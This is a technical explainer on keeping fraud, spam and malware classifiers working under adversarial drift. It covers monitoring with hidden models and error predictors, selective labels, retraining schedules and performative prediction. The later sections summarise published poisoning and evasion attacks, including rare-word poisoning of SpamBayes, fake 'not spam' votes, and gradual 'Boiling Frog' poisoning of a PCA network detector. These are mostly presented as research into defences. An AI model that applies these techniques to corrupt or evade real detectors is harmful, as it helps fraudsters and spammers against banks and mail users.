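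Their alternative, Predict-Detect, uses two models. It ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and assigns them alternately to the models, so that each gets a similar share of useful ones. The visible model makes every decision. The hidden model classifies the same inputs, but its outputs stay inside the system, so attackers can't learn by probing which of its features matter. An attacker who fools the visible model will probably fool the hidden one only some of the time, so the two will start to disagree.

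The system keeps a running average of this disagreement, in which older inputs gradually lose weight. If the average moves more than three standard deviations from its level in the training data, the system collects the next 500 inputs and asks for their labels. It retrains both models only if those labels confirm a significant loss of accuracy. The phishing results were:

| Monitoring method | Alarm | Inputs labelled | Average accuracy |
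|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 68.9% |
| Margin monitor (MD3) | No | 0% | 68.5% |
| Predict-Detect, same feature split after retraining | Yes | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Predict-Detect, new feature split after retraining | Yes | 2.5% | 91.3% |
| Error rate, with every label available at once | Yes | 100% | 93.8% |

The averages include the half of the stream before the attack, so accuracy under the margin monitor must have been about 50% or lower during the attack, no better than guessing. Results on the other three datasets were similar. In a longer test with five successive attacks on the phishing classifier, the margin monitor raised only two alarms, and accuracy averaged 62.4%. Predict-Detect averaged 93.1% or 94.7%, depending on how it split the features after retraining.

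Hiding features lowers accuracy. On the phishing data, a model with all the features reached 96.3% accuracy, while the weaker of two models with half the features each reached 92.1%. The loss was much smaller on a spam dataset, from 96.2% to 95.9%, and on an intrusion dataset, from 98.1% to 97.1%. Hiding only a tenth of the features caused extra false alarms on two of the four datasets, so Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding between a quarter and a half.

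The experiment is good evidence that margin monitoring can fail against a deliberate attacker. It is weaker evidence that Predict-Detect would work at a bank, because the attacker did not know that a hidden model existed, the legitimate inputs never drifted, and the requested labels arrived immediately.

The simulated prevalence of 50% also made the signal far stronger than it would be in fraud detection. At the bank, 100 disguised frauds a day can raise the disagreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the two models normally disagree on 5% of payments, a rise of that size reaches three standard errors only after about 430,000 payments, or more than four days' traffic. The operator can detect the rise sooner by counting only payments that the visible model passes and the hidden model flags. If these normally make up 0.3% of traffic and the hidden model still flags all 100 frauds,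 about 27,000 payments are enough.

### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Solozobov tested how three signals that need no labels respond to different kinds of drift: the distribution of the inputs, the distribution of the model's scores, and the model's uncertainty. The data were 590,540 online payments from a public dataset, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, monitored five later 30-day periods, and merged the three signals into one combined score. A drift counted as detected if the combined score differed clearly from its value without the drift.

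| Simulated drift | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Random noise, plus altered fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as genuine, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, relabelling cut the recorded fraud rate to 0.2% by the final period, and the model's F1 fell to 0.008, but the monitors gave the same readings as before. This result was certain in advance because the monitors use only features and the scores calculated from them, and neither had changed. The case does not show how often such drift happens in practice.

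The perfect scores in the other two cases are no more informative about evasion. Solozobov added noise to payments in general, which raised the inputs' PSI to between 12.9 and 15.1, but fraudsters can change only their own payments. Real evasion usually alters P(X), but so slightly that a monitor designed for broad changes may miss it.

### Predicting the fraud model's mistakes

Another way to detect drift before labels arrive is to train a second model to predict the detector's mistakes. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Mastercard, called PRODEM, in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. (This is Akshay Sethi, not the Tegjyot Sethi who designed Predict-Detect.) Unlike the fraud model, the model that checks it doesn't have to be fast or easy to explain, so PRODEM can use a larger neural network to learn where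 the fraud model makes mistakes.

When PRODEM predicts that a payment was misclassified, it counts a false alarm if the payment was flagged and a missed fraud if it was passed. It issues an alert when estimated false alarms rise by more than 25% or the estimated share of fraud value caught falls by more than 25%.

PRODEM, which predicts a fraud model's errors, was tested on nine months of card payments and nine months of account data. The fraud model was trained on months 1 and 2, PRODEM was trained on the model's errors in month 3, and months 4 to 9 were monitored. On both datasets PRODEM raised the alarm in month 7, while monitors based on input distributions or model confidence did so in month 8 or 9. About two thirds of the errors PRODEM predicted on the card payments were real, and it found 64% of all errors.

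This is encouraging, but the timetable assumes that the labels for month 3 arrived in time to train PRODEM. The researchers say fraud labels take one to six months to arrive. With a six-month delay, the training data would not be complete until month 9. If the delay were only one month, the bank would know the fraud model's true error rate for month 6 by the end of month 7, so it would need an estimate less. Also, the printed formula for the share of fraud value caught divides by the true value of all fraud, which nobody knows until the labels arrive.

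PRODEM's estimates were most accurate for false alarms. On the card payments, false alarms rose by 201% over the six months, and PRODEM estimated a rise of 170%. The share of fraud value caught fell by 56%, but PRODEM estimated a fall of only 34%. One would expect a system that learns from past mistakes to underestimate this fall, since a new fraud tactic may not resemble any of them. Both fraud models deteriorated during the test, so it did not measure how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was still performing well.

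### Evading the drift detector

Attackers who know how a monitor works may be able to hide from it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) studies detectors that compare the data in two time windows. It proves that which drift stays hidden depends on how the detector chooses its windows, no matter how good its statistical test is.

| Windows compared | Changes that stay hidden, even with unlimited data |
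|---|---|
| Two adjacent windows that move forward together | Any pattern that repeats with the length of a window |
| A fixed reference window and a moving one | The same, if the average matches the reference |
| A growing reference window and a moving one | Only changes that end within the initial reference period and match its average |

For example, if a detector compares the last seven days with the seven days before, each window covers one full week. Fraud that peaks every Saturday then has the same average in both windows, whichever day they start. In simulations with streams of 1,000 inputs, the detectors missed or caught drift almost exactly as the theory predicts.

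An attacker would find it hard to fully exploit periodic drift that two moving windows miss, because a campaign is not yet periodic when it begins. The windows could still catch the start if enough inputs change. Hinder and colleagues say that such hidden drift might also be numerically unstable. They find that combining detectors lets less drift go unnoticed, because a change has to escape all of them. For example, an operator could compare this week both with last week and with a growing record of earlier weeks.

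The same blind spot can be useful. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-day windows responded to weekends, while one-week windows did not and mainly detected the leak. One-week windows would also work better for the loan spam that stopped every weekend.

Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who had to evade both a malware classifier and a drift detector. Each month the defender's analysts inspected the 500 programs the drift detector ranked as most unusual, so a disguised program had to be classified as legitimate and stay off that list. The attacker knew 10% of the defender's training data and practised on substitute models.

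Larger changes to the malware almost always helped the attacker when the classifier ran alone. On Windows malware, the smallest changes fooled the classifier about 78% of the time, and the largest fooled it in nearly every case. When a drift detector called CADE was also running, enlarging an already large change could make the attack less successful. CADE measures how far a program lies from the centre of each known class, and heavily altered malware ended up far from the legitimate programs as well as the malicious ones.

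Transcendent, the other drift detector, was easier to fool with large changes. The version that Yang and colleagues tested treats a program as typical if it lies far from the boundary on the side of its predicted class. MD3 has the same weakness because it also treats a confident classification as a sign that nothing is wrong. A monitor that measures distance from known legitimate data is therefore a useful addition to one based on the boundary. However, the defender in this study was well staffed. On the Windows data, 500 inspections covered about 8% of the month's programs, and attackers could hide more easily from a smaller team.

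### A monitoring set-up for the bank

The bank needs several monitors that miss different kinds of drift, but few enough that staff will investigate every alarm. The limits in this table are starting points, which the bank should adjust by testing them on data from past months.

| What the bank checks | Alarm | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Daily: share of checked alerts that are correct | Three standard errors below normal | Compare with early fraud reports and with the number of frauds confirmed |
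| Daily: missed frauds reported within a week, for payments of the same age | Three standard errors above normal | Look for what the missed frauds have in common; prepare to retrain |
| Daily: payments in a few narrow groups, such as those just below a decision limit | Three standard errors from the same weekday in past weeks | Check holidays, promotions and software releases, then label a sample from the group |
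| Daily: payments that only the hidden model flags | Three standard errors above normal | Label a sample of them; retrain if they confirm a loss of accuracy |
| Weekly: PSI of inputs and scores | Above 0.2 | Look for a broken data feed or a new product before suspecting an attack |
| Monthly: both error rates on payments old enough to have reliable labels | Clearly worse than in the last test | Retrain, and find out why the faster checks missed it |

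The monthly check should take place even if nothing else has raised an alarm. Solozobov suggests comparing a model's predictions with true labels at intervals of less than 30 days, though that figure depends heavily on an assumption about how quickly evidence becomes outdated.

A small random audit is no substitute, because 1,000 randomly chosen payments that the model had passed would contain, on average, 0.4 missed frauds before the disguise and 1.4 afterwards. The bank will learn more per label by choosing cases likely to be informative.

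No single alarm should trigger retraining automatically, because the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the share of correct alerts falls from 32% to 15%. If early reports of missed fraud rise from 12 to 42 for each day's payments, fraudsters have probably found a way to evade the model, and the bank should collect examples of the new fraud and retrain. If the reports stay at 12 and investigators confirm fewer frauds, the fraudsters have probably gone elsewhere, and the model can stay as it is. If the number of confirmed frauds holds steady while the number of alerts doubles, genuine customers have changed their behaviour, and the bank needs fresh examples of legitimate payments.

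## Collecting labels and retraining

Before the bank can retrain its model on a new kind of fraud, it needs labelled examples, but detectors get labels mostly for the cases they let through. When the bank refuses a payment, nobody loses money, so nobody reports a fraud. Similarly, when a mail provider deletes a message, the recipient can't say whether it was genuine.

### What blocked cases hide

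When a bank blocks someone from opening an account, it can never confirm whether the application was fraudulent (*Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, 2022). Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

Suppose the bank from the monitoring example automatically refuses all 500 payments that its model flags each day. Of these, 160 are fraudulent and 340 are genuine. Cardholders later report the 40 frauds that the model missed. The bank has two obvious ways to build its next training set, and both go wrong:

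- **Count every refusal as fraud.** The training data gains 540 "frauds" a day, but 340 of them (63%) are genuine payments. The next model learns to refuse similar customers, and their refusals become training data in turn.
- **Leave out the refusals.** The training data gains only 40 frauds a day, all of a kind that the current model misses. A model trained on them has no recent examples of the 160 frauds that the old model stopped, and may let them through again.

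### Releasing a few blocked cases at random

A common remedy is a control group, which Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel company Booking.com describe in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*. The company always approves a certain percentage of transactions, whatever their score, and waits to see which are fraudulent. The researchers warn that this is expensive because the company knowingly lets some fraud through.

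If the bank releases 2% of its refusals, it approves ten more payments a day, about three of them fraudulent. At $200 per fraud, this costs about $640 a day. In return, about seven honest customers complete their purchases. After a month the bank has 300 payments whose true labels it will eventually learn, enough to estimate the share of refusals that are correct to within about five percentage points.

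The released payments also allow a fair comparison between an old model and its replacement. If the new model would approve 100 payments that the old one refuses, only those that were released can show which model is right.

Fraudsters can exploit random release if the bank makes a new random draw for every attempt. Someone who retries a refused payment 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The bank can prevent this by deciding once for each card and capping what a released card may spend. However, payments above the cap are then never released, so the bank still learns nothing about them.

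Other operators face different trade-offs. A mail provider can put a suspicious message in the junk folder instead of deleting it and see whether the recipient moves it to the inbox, though many people never look in the junk folder. A security team can hardly let a suspected intrusion reach a real server, but it may be able to redirect the connection to an isolated copy.

### Reweighting by the chance of release

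Released payments are rare in the training data, so the bank has to give them more weight. If a payment had probability q of being released, the bank multiplies that payment's training loss by 1/q. At 2%, each released payment counts as 50. This corrects the bias exactly on average, because a payment that enters the data with probability q and weight 1/q has an expected contribution equal to its own loss. The bank can also vary the probability, releasing 5% of borderline refusals with a weight of 20 and 0.5% of the most suspicious with a weight of 200.

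Weighting the released payments makes the model noisier. On an average day the bank releases 3.2 frauds, which stand for the 160 it refused. But the number released varies by chance, so one day's estimate of 160 has a standard error of about 90. Averaging over 30 days reduces this to about 16. A single mislabelled payment also counts as 50 mistakes. Tax and colleagues note that removing bias almost always increases the variance of a model's predictions, sometimes enough to make the model worse overall. Most methods try to remove all the bias. Limiting the largest weights is a simple way to accept a little bias in exchange for less noise, but the best way to do this is still an open question.

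### Choosing which cases to investigate

Investigators can also supply labels, but examining cases for that purpose leaves them less time to catch fraud. Random checks are the least efficient. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) finds that their detection rate rises only in proportion to the number of checks. At the bank, 500 random checks a day would find about one fraud, whereas the 500 payments with the highest scores contain 160.

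But always checking the cases with the highest scores can prevent a model from learning. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model after each investigation. The probability of fraud depended on two characteristics of a claim, each between 0 and 1 and each with a true weight of 1. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted probability, it chose a claim with both characteristics equal to 1 every time. From such claims, the insurer could estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates of the weights had settled on the wrong values.

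The insurer recovered the true weights when it chose claims to investigate at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud. It found less fraud this way because it now tended to investigate middling claims, 73% of which are fraudulent at the true weights, compared with 88% of claims with both characteristics at 1. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that the random method always works, and their simulated fraudsters never changed their behaviour.

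The same method would be more expensive at the bank, where fraud is rare. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 80% of investigations would go to the flagged payments, which contain 160 of the 200 frauds. The other 20% would be spread over 99,500 payments that the model passes, and most of those investigations would find no fraud.

Active learning tries to make better use of this effort by picking the cases whose labels should improve the model most. The simplest version picks the cases the model is least certain about. Tax and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. A few labels will greatly reduce the model's uncertainty about payments to a kind of merchant the bank has never seen before. But if a scam victim's transfer looks exactly like a transfer to a builder, the model will be just as uncertain after another hundred labels.

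Attackers can also avoid the cases the deployed model is uncertain about, as they did in Sethi and Kantardzic's test of margin monitoring. An operator should therefore reserve some labels for randomly chosen cases and for cases where a hidden model disagrees with the deployed one.

A small number of well-timed labels can provide most of the accuracy gained from labeling everything. In Sethi and Kantardzic's phishing test, the first 500 labels raised average accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and the other 19,500 added only 2.5. But half the inputs in that test were malicious. At the bank, 500 consecutive payments would contain about one fraud, so good timing alone would not provide enough examples of fraud.

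For malware, fresh labels appear to matter more than new features. In experiments on Windows and Android programs, Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, separated the effect of features that had not existed before, such as calls to a new library, from the effect of shifts in the values of existing features. New features had little effect on detection compared with shifted values. An operator with a limited budget should probably label recent programs before adding features. Zhang also points to methods that reduce the cost by labelling only the programs that have drifted.

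### Two kinds of labels in card fraud

Investigators' labels differ from those that arrive later, and mixing the two can waste the most recent information. Suppose the bank now lets flagged payments through unless an investigator stops them, and its investigators check 100 payments a day, of which about 32 are fraudulent. The other 99,900 payments include 168 frauds, or 0.17%, and their labels take a month to arrive.

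After two months, the bank has about 3 million delayed labels, all from the first month. It has only 3,000 investigated alerts from the second month. If it combines everything into one training set, the second month makes up about a thousandth of the data.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared ways of handling this and found that the best was to train one classifier on investigators' verdicts and another on delayed labels, then combine their outputs. The first learns from recent cases to distinguish fraud from genuine payments that look suspicious. The second learns what ordinary payments look like, which investigators seldom see. On real transactions, this substantially increased the share of alerts that were correct. A later study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million card transactions from three years, so the problem they describe is not just an artefact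 of a small dataset.

### When to retrain, and on what data

An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule or when a monitor raises an alarm. Scheduled retraining works even when every monitor has missed the change, but it can leave a known weakness unfixed until the next date. An alarm allows a faster response, but only to changes the monitors can detect. It makes sense to use both, retraining on a schedule at minimum and again whenever labels confirm a loss of accuracy.

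A fraud model may need retraining even when neither customers nor fraudsters have done anything new. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that checks for fraud both at login and at payment. When the shop updates its login model, different fraudsters reach the payment stage, and the payment model receives data unlike its training data. Teams that run such models need to tell each other about updates.

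Choosing how much history to use is harder. A short window lets the model adapt quickly, but it leaves out older attacks. If the bank trains on the last 60 days, the data contain no examples of a fraud that disappeared 90 days ago. According to Tax and colleagues, fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the system still catches them. The operator can keep a store of old attacks and add some examples of each to every training set.

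That store should also include legitimate cases from the same periods. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise old data instead of fraud, as in tests whose malicious and legitimate examples come from different months.

The last choice is whether to train a new model or update the existing one. Much research concentrates on updating because it takes less computing, but Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies can retrain from scratch every day. This also makes it easier to remove bad examples, including any that attackers have planted. Updating suits systems that must respond to each label as it arrives, as FraudFox does when it adjusts the weights of its risk models.

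### How much retraining recovers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, measured how well text-message spam filters detect newer spam. They collected 76,577 spam messages that people had complained about on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023. They then trained the same kind of classifier four times, each time on data up to a different year. The table shows each classifier's detection rate on spam from the first quarter of later years.

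| Training data up to | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 77.7% | 60.3% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 68.4% | 52.3% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | – | – | 99.9% | 100% |

The 2012 model had caught 99.0% of spam in held-back messages from its own dataset. Age alone cannot explain why it caught less in later messages, because the 2015 model had newer data and did worse than the 2012 model in every later period. The 2012 dataset contains only 747 spam messages, all in English, while the later spam is in dozens of languages. The two newer models had also trained on messages from Twitter and Weibo, the same sources as the test. Much of the gap between the older and newer models is probably due to these differences in language and source.

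The two newer models, from 2018 and 2021, allow a fairer comparison. The 2018 model lost less than one percentage point between early 2019 and early 2023 without any retraining. In early 2022, though, it missed 1.31% of spam, while the 2021 model, trained with three more years of data, missed 0.15%.

The table leaves out false alarms, which could considerably change how its results should be interpreted. The training data contained far more spam than legitimate messages. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar classifier on equal numbers of both, it caught 99.2% of the spam but also flagged 70.8% of the legitimate texts. After they added ordinary tweets to the training data as examples of legitimate text, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7% and the detection rate to 96.4%. An operator who retrains only on newly reported spam could end up with a filter that flags nearly all messages,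 both spam and legitimate.

### Retraining on simulated attacks

Operators don't have to wait for real attackers to supply every example. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a procedure that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, have a simulated attacker look for the best disguise against that classifier.
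3. Add any new disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the simulated attacker finds nothing new.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. The simulated attacker picks a feature at random, makes the change that helps most, and moves on to another. It weighs a more innocent score against a penalty for the changes, much like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

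Let L_A(θ) be the classifier's loss when every malicious example appears in its best disguise, and L_R(θ) its loss on the enlarged training set. When the procedure stops, the training set contains the best disguises against the final classifier, so L_A(θ) ≤ L_R(θ). A low final training loss therefore guarantees a low loss against this attacker. This guarantee requires the operator to keep every simulated attack, because deleting or down-weighting some of them to restore the original balance breaks the inequality.

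On a collection of Enron emails, ordinary linear classifiers did badly when the simulated spammer could change messages easily. After retraining, they performed almost equally well however easily the spammer could change messages. Retraining did not noticeably harm accuracy on unaltered inputs, though the main evidence comes from images of handwritten digits.

The guarantee applies only if the simulated attacker disguises spam at least as well as real spammers do. Some errors in the simulation seem harmless, since the retrained filters stayed effective when the operator used the wrong formula for the spammer's costs. But that spammer still changed the same word features as the simulated one. Retraining against an attacker who only rewrites words will not prepare a filter for messages that hide their text in an image.

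Human attackers may also be weaker than the simulated one. In an earlier experiment, volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen used a model of the volunteers' behaviour as the simulated attacker, and the retrained filter caught more of the emails the volunteers had written. The volunteers were much less successful than the automated attack. Ten emails are too few to settle the question, and spammers can now also automate their rewriting.

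Li, Zhang and colleagues tried a narrower version of this defence against invisible and look-alike characters in text messages. They trained their classifier on 1,125 disguised messages, then tested it on another 250 spam messages disguised with the same techniques. The most effective technique got 20% of the messages past the classifier before this training and 4.8% afterwards. This is a worthwhile gain against known techniques, but they did not test the classifier on techniques missing from its training.

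### How quickly retraining has to work

Faster retraining reduces what each attack earns and may make it unprofitable. Suppose a new variant of a fraud costs $10,000 to develop and earns $2,000 a day until the bank stops it. It breaks even after five days, or after six hours if automation cuts the development cost to $500.

| Bank stops the variant after | Profit if development costs $10,000 | Profit if development costs $500 |
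|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $18,000 | $27,500 |
| 4 days | –$2,000 | $7,500 |

A bank that cuts its response time from 14 days to 4 removes the reason to attack if variants are expensive to develop, but still leaves fraudsters a large profit if variants are cheap. The bank's losses may not fall much either, because fraudsters can launch another cheap variant as soon as the bank stops the last one. Their average daily profit is then e − d/T, where e is the daily earnings, d the cost of developing a variant and T the number of days each variant lasts. When e is $2,000 and d is $500, cutting T from 14 to 4 lowers the profit only from $1,964 a day to $1,875.

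This assumes that a variant earns its full amount from the first day. Tax and colleagues observe that fraudsters tend to increase the frequency of successful attacks gradually. If a variant earns $200 on the first day and its daily earnings rise by $200 each day, it earns $21,000 in 14 days but $2,000 in four. After $500 in development costs, stopping it after four days rather than 14 reduces its average daily profit from $1,464 to $375. Stopping variants quickly is therefore most valuable against attacks that take time to grow.

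More frequent retraining shortens only the wait between receiving a label and using it. If the bank retrains weekly, a new label waits three and a half days on average before it affects the model. With daily retraining, it waits half a day. Saving three days matters if labels arrive within a week, but much less if they take a month. No schedule based on confirmed labels is likely to stop a variant within six hours. If variants are easy to produce, the bank may do better to reduce what each one can earn, for example with lower limits on new accounts.

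### Whether repeated retraining settles

A bank that keeps retraining might hope to reach a model that no longer needs to change. Research on performative prediction gives a condition under which this happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of data D(θ) moves by at most ε. The distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.
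- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best parameters.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the data change little when the model changes, and the retrained model changes little when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.2 and β/γ is 2, this factor is 0.4, and after five rounds at most about 1% of the original distance remains. If the factor is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks either of the required properties, retraining may never converge.

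Attackers who switch abruptly can violate the condition. Suppose a filter gives every message that contains a certain phrase the same spam score p, between 0 and 1. Spammers use the phrase whenever p is below 0.5 and drop it otherwise. If the operator starts with p = 1, spammers avoid the phrase, only genuine messages contain it, and retraining sets p to 0. Assume spammers then send so much spam containing the phrase that genuine messages hardly affect the score. Retraining sets p back to 1, and the scores alternate forever, like the results in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game. A tiny change in p around 0.5 replaces all the data at once, so no finite ε can describe the reaction.

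This example is based on one by Perdomo and colleagues. With squared error as the loss, every retrained model has a loss of 1, the highest possible, on the data that follow. An operator who left p at 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

How abruptly real attackers switch depends partly on what they know. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that people with perfect knowledge of a classifier either move exactly to its boundary or don't move at all, so the overall response jumps. If even a small random share of people never respond, a stable model may not exist. When people aim at slightly wrong targets, the response becomes smooth and stable models exist again.

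Their examples suggest that both patterns occur. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at a widely used cut-off of 620. Scores in New York school exams jumped at the pass mark because teachers who knew the mark were adjusting grades. The jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading. Fraudsters who have found a bank's limit are in a similar position to the teachers. Keeping scores secret and giving vague reasons for refusals may therefore make retraining steadier and probing harder.

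An operator can check for cycles by scoring a fixed set of old cases with each new model. Retraining is probably settling if the scores change less each time, but not if they swing back and forth. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easy to test by retraining on the data that a model brought about and checking whether the result is the same model. Showing that a model is the best possible would require knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

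Two changes can dampen the swings. One is to penalize large parameter values, which increases γ and makes each retrained model differ less from the last, but also makes it fit current attacks less closely. The other is to retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this method converges for a broader class of problems and reports that it also converged faster in tests.

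Memory helps even in the phrase example, which has no stable model. If the operator sets p to the average label over all past rounds, its successive values are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. They approach 0.5, where the loss is lowest. However, a model with a long memory takes longer to respond to a new attack.

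## Protecting the training data from attackers

When a detector learns from recent data, some of that data comes from attackers, so each retraining gives them another chance to poison the next version. The operator therefore has to decide which new examples to trust.

### False labels and misleading examples

Some attackers poison the training data with false labels, for example by reporting spam as legitimate. Others supply correctly labeled examples that lead the detector to learn the wrong rule, so checking the labels does not catch them.

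*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on the training data of Polygraph, a research system that learned to recognise worms (programs that spread by themselves) from features their copies shared. An attacker could put the same irrelevant feature in every early copy, so that Polygraph learned to require it, then leave it out of later copies to evade detection. An analyst checking the labels would have found no errors, because the early copies were worms.

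How attackers can get data into the training set depends on where the operator collects the data. The user of a personal spam filter supplies the labels. Huang and colleagues think it is hard to trick people into labelling spam as genuine, but easier to trick them into labelling genuine mail as spam. Anomaly detectors often train on unlabelled traffic, so anyone who can send traffic can add to the training data. Malware researchers collect samples from public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers can supply these samples too.

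A card fraudster could make odd-looking payments with their own card. If the bank phones to check, the fraudster truthfully confirms them, and the bank records more genuine payments that look like fraud.

### False reports to a webmail provider

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, documented poisoning at a large webmail provider that relied on users' votes to identify spam. Spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts, which sent spam and voted "not spam" on spam they received. These votes let the spammers keep sending from the same network addresses for longer.

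Suppose 40 honest users report a message as spam and 400 hijacked accounts vote that it is not. If every vote counts equally, the hijacked accounts have 91% of the vote.

The researchers looked for clusters of accounts in four months of votes and found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for accounts that send spam. The number of accounts shows that the practice was widespread, but it doesn't measure how much extra spam reached people's inboxes.

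Even a false positive rate of 0.17% would wrongly implicate 170,000 people at a provider with 100 million honest users. Ignoring the votes of suspicious accounts is therefore a sensible first step before considering whether to close the accounts, because an honest user would hardly notice that their votes no longer counted.

### Teaching a spam filter to reject genuine mail

The webmail votes came from a working system, whereas the best-known studies of misleading examples are laboratory experiments. These show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sent messages full of ordinary words, which the filter correctly learned as spam. The attack aimed to make the filter reject so much genuine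 mail that the user would switch it off and see all the spam.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g is the share of genuine messages that contain it, the basic score is s/(s + g). Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 genuine and 5,000 spam messages, and then learns from 100 attack messages that contain both of the words below:

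| Word | Genuine messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

This example leaves out the real filter's adjustment, which pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. The common word's score barely changes, but the rare word goes from a strong sign of genuine mail to a strong sign of spam. Huang and colleagues explain that any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next genuine message, but several rare words probably will. An attacker who poisons most rare words at once therefore affects a lot of mail.

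In the main experiment, the filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The attack messages contained 90,000 words common in online newsgroups. Once these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine mail.

That 1% understates how much of the data the attacker controlled. At 2% of the total, attack messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% the attacker would have supplied roughly three quarters of the words. Limiting the number of messages from each sender would not address this, and limiting their length would only make the attacker split the words among more messages.

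Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets, which is a rough estimate because there were only 20 targets.

One of the two defences tested, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it causes too many extra errors. In tests on 50 emails, each message stuffed with dictionary words reduced the number of genuine emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off perfectly separated the attack messages from ordinary spam. RONI failed against attacks targeting a particular email, because that email was not in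 the test set and the attack did little harm to the ones that were.

RONI can also discard useful data. Huang and colleagues report that after RONI had screened 1,000 training messages, the share of spam the filter recognised rose from 80% to 87%, but the share of genuine mail it recognised fell from 98% to 95%. Many users would not accept that loss in exchange for catching more spam.

The other defence resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining, on the theory that poisoning raises the scores of spam and genuine mail together. It kept genuine mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

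### Shifting a network detector's idea of normal

Attackers can also poison a detector so that it misses a later attack. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and flagged traffic that did not fit them.

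The simulated attacker aimed to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target, along one route through the network. In the week before the attack, a compromised node added irregular traffic to that route. PCA models variation in its training data, so it treated large swings on the route as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route's links doubled that share, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. (Huang and colleagues later reported 28% for the 10% increase.) If the attacker increased the traffic volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading the detector reached 50%.

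The gradual attack, named "Boiling Frog" after the folk tale, exploits a common way of cleaning training data. Each week, the operator removes everything the current detector flags and retrains on the rest. The attacker adds a small amount of extra traffic, which passes this check and shifts the model slightly. The shifted model accepts a larger amount the following week.

The percentages in the two experiments measure different things. The SpamBayes attacker wrote 1% of the messages and controlled their text completely, while the network attacker could add to the traffic other people were sending but could not replace any measurement.

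Making the detector learn more patterns did not help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence that Huang and colleagues describe as a more robust version of PCA. The defence measures variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the measurements from their median. Suppose seven measurements on a link are 98, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101 and 102. Their standard deviation is about 1.2 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker pushes the last measurement up to 140, the standard deviation rises to about 14, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

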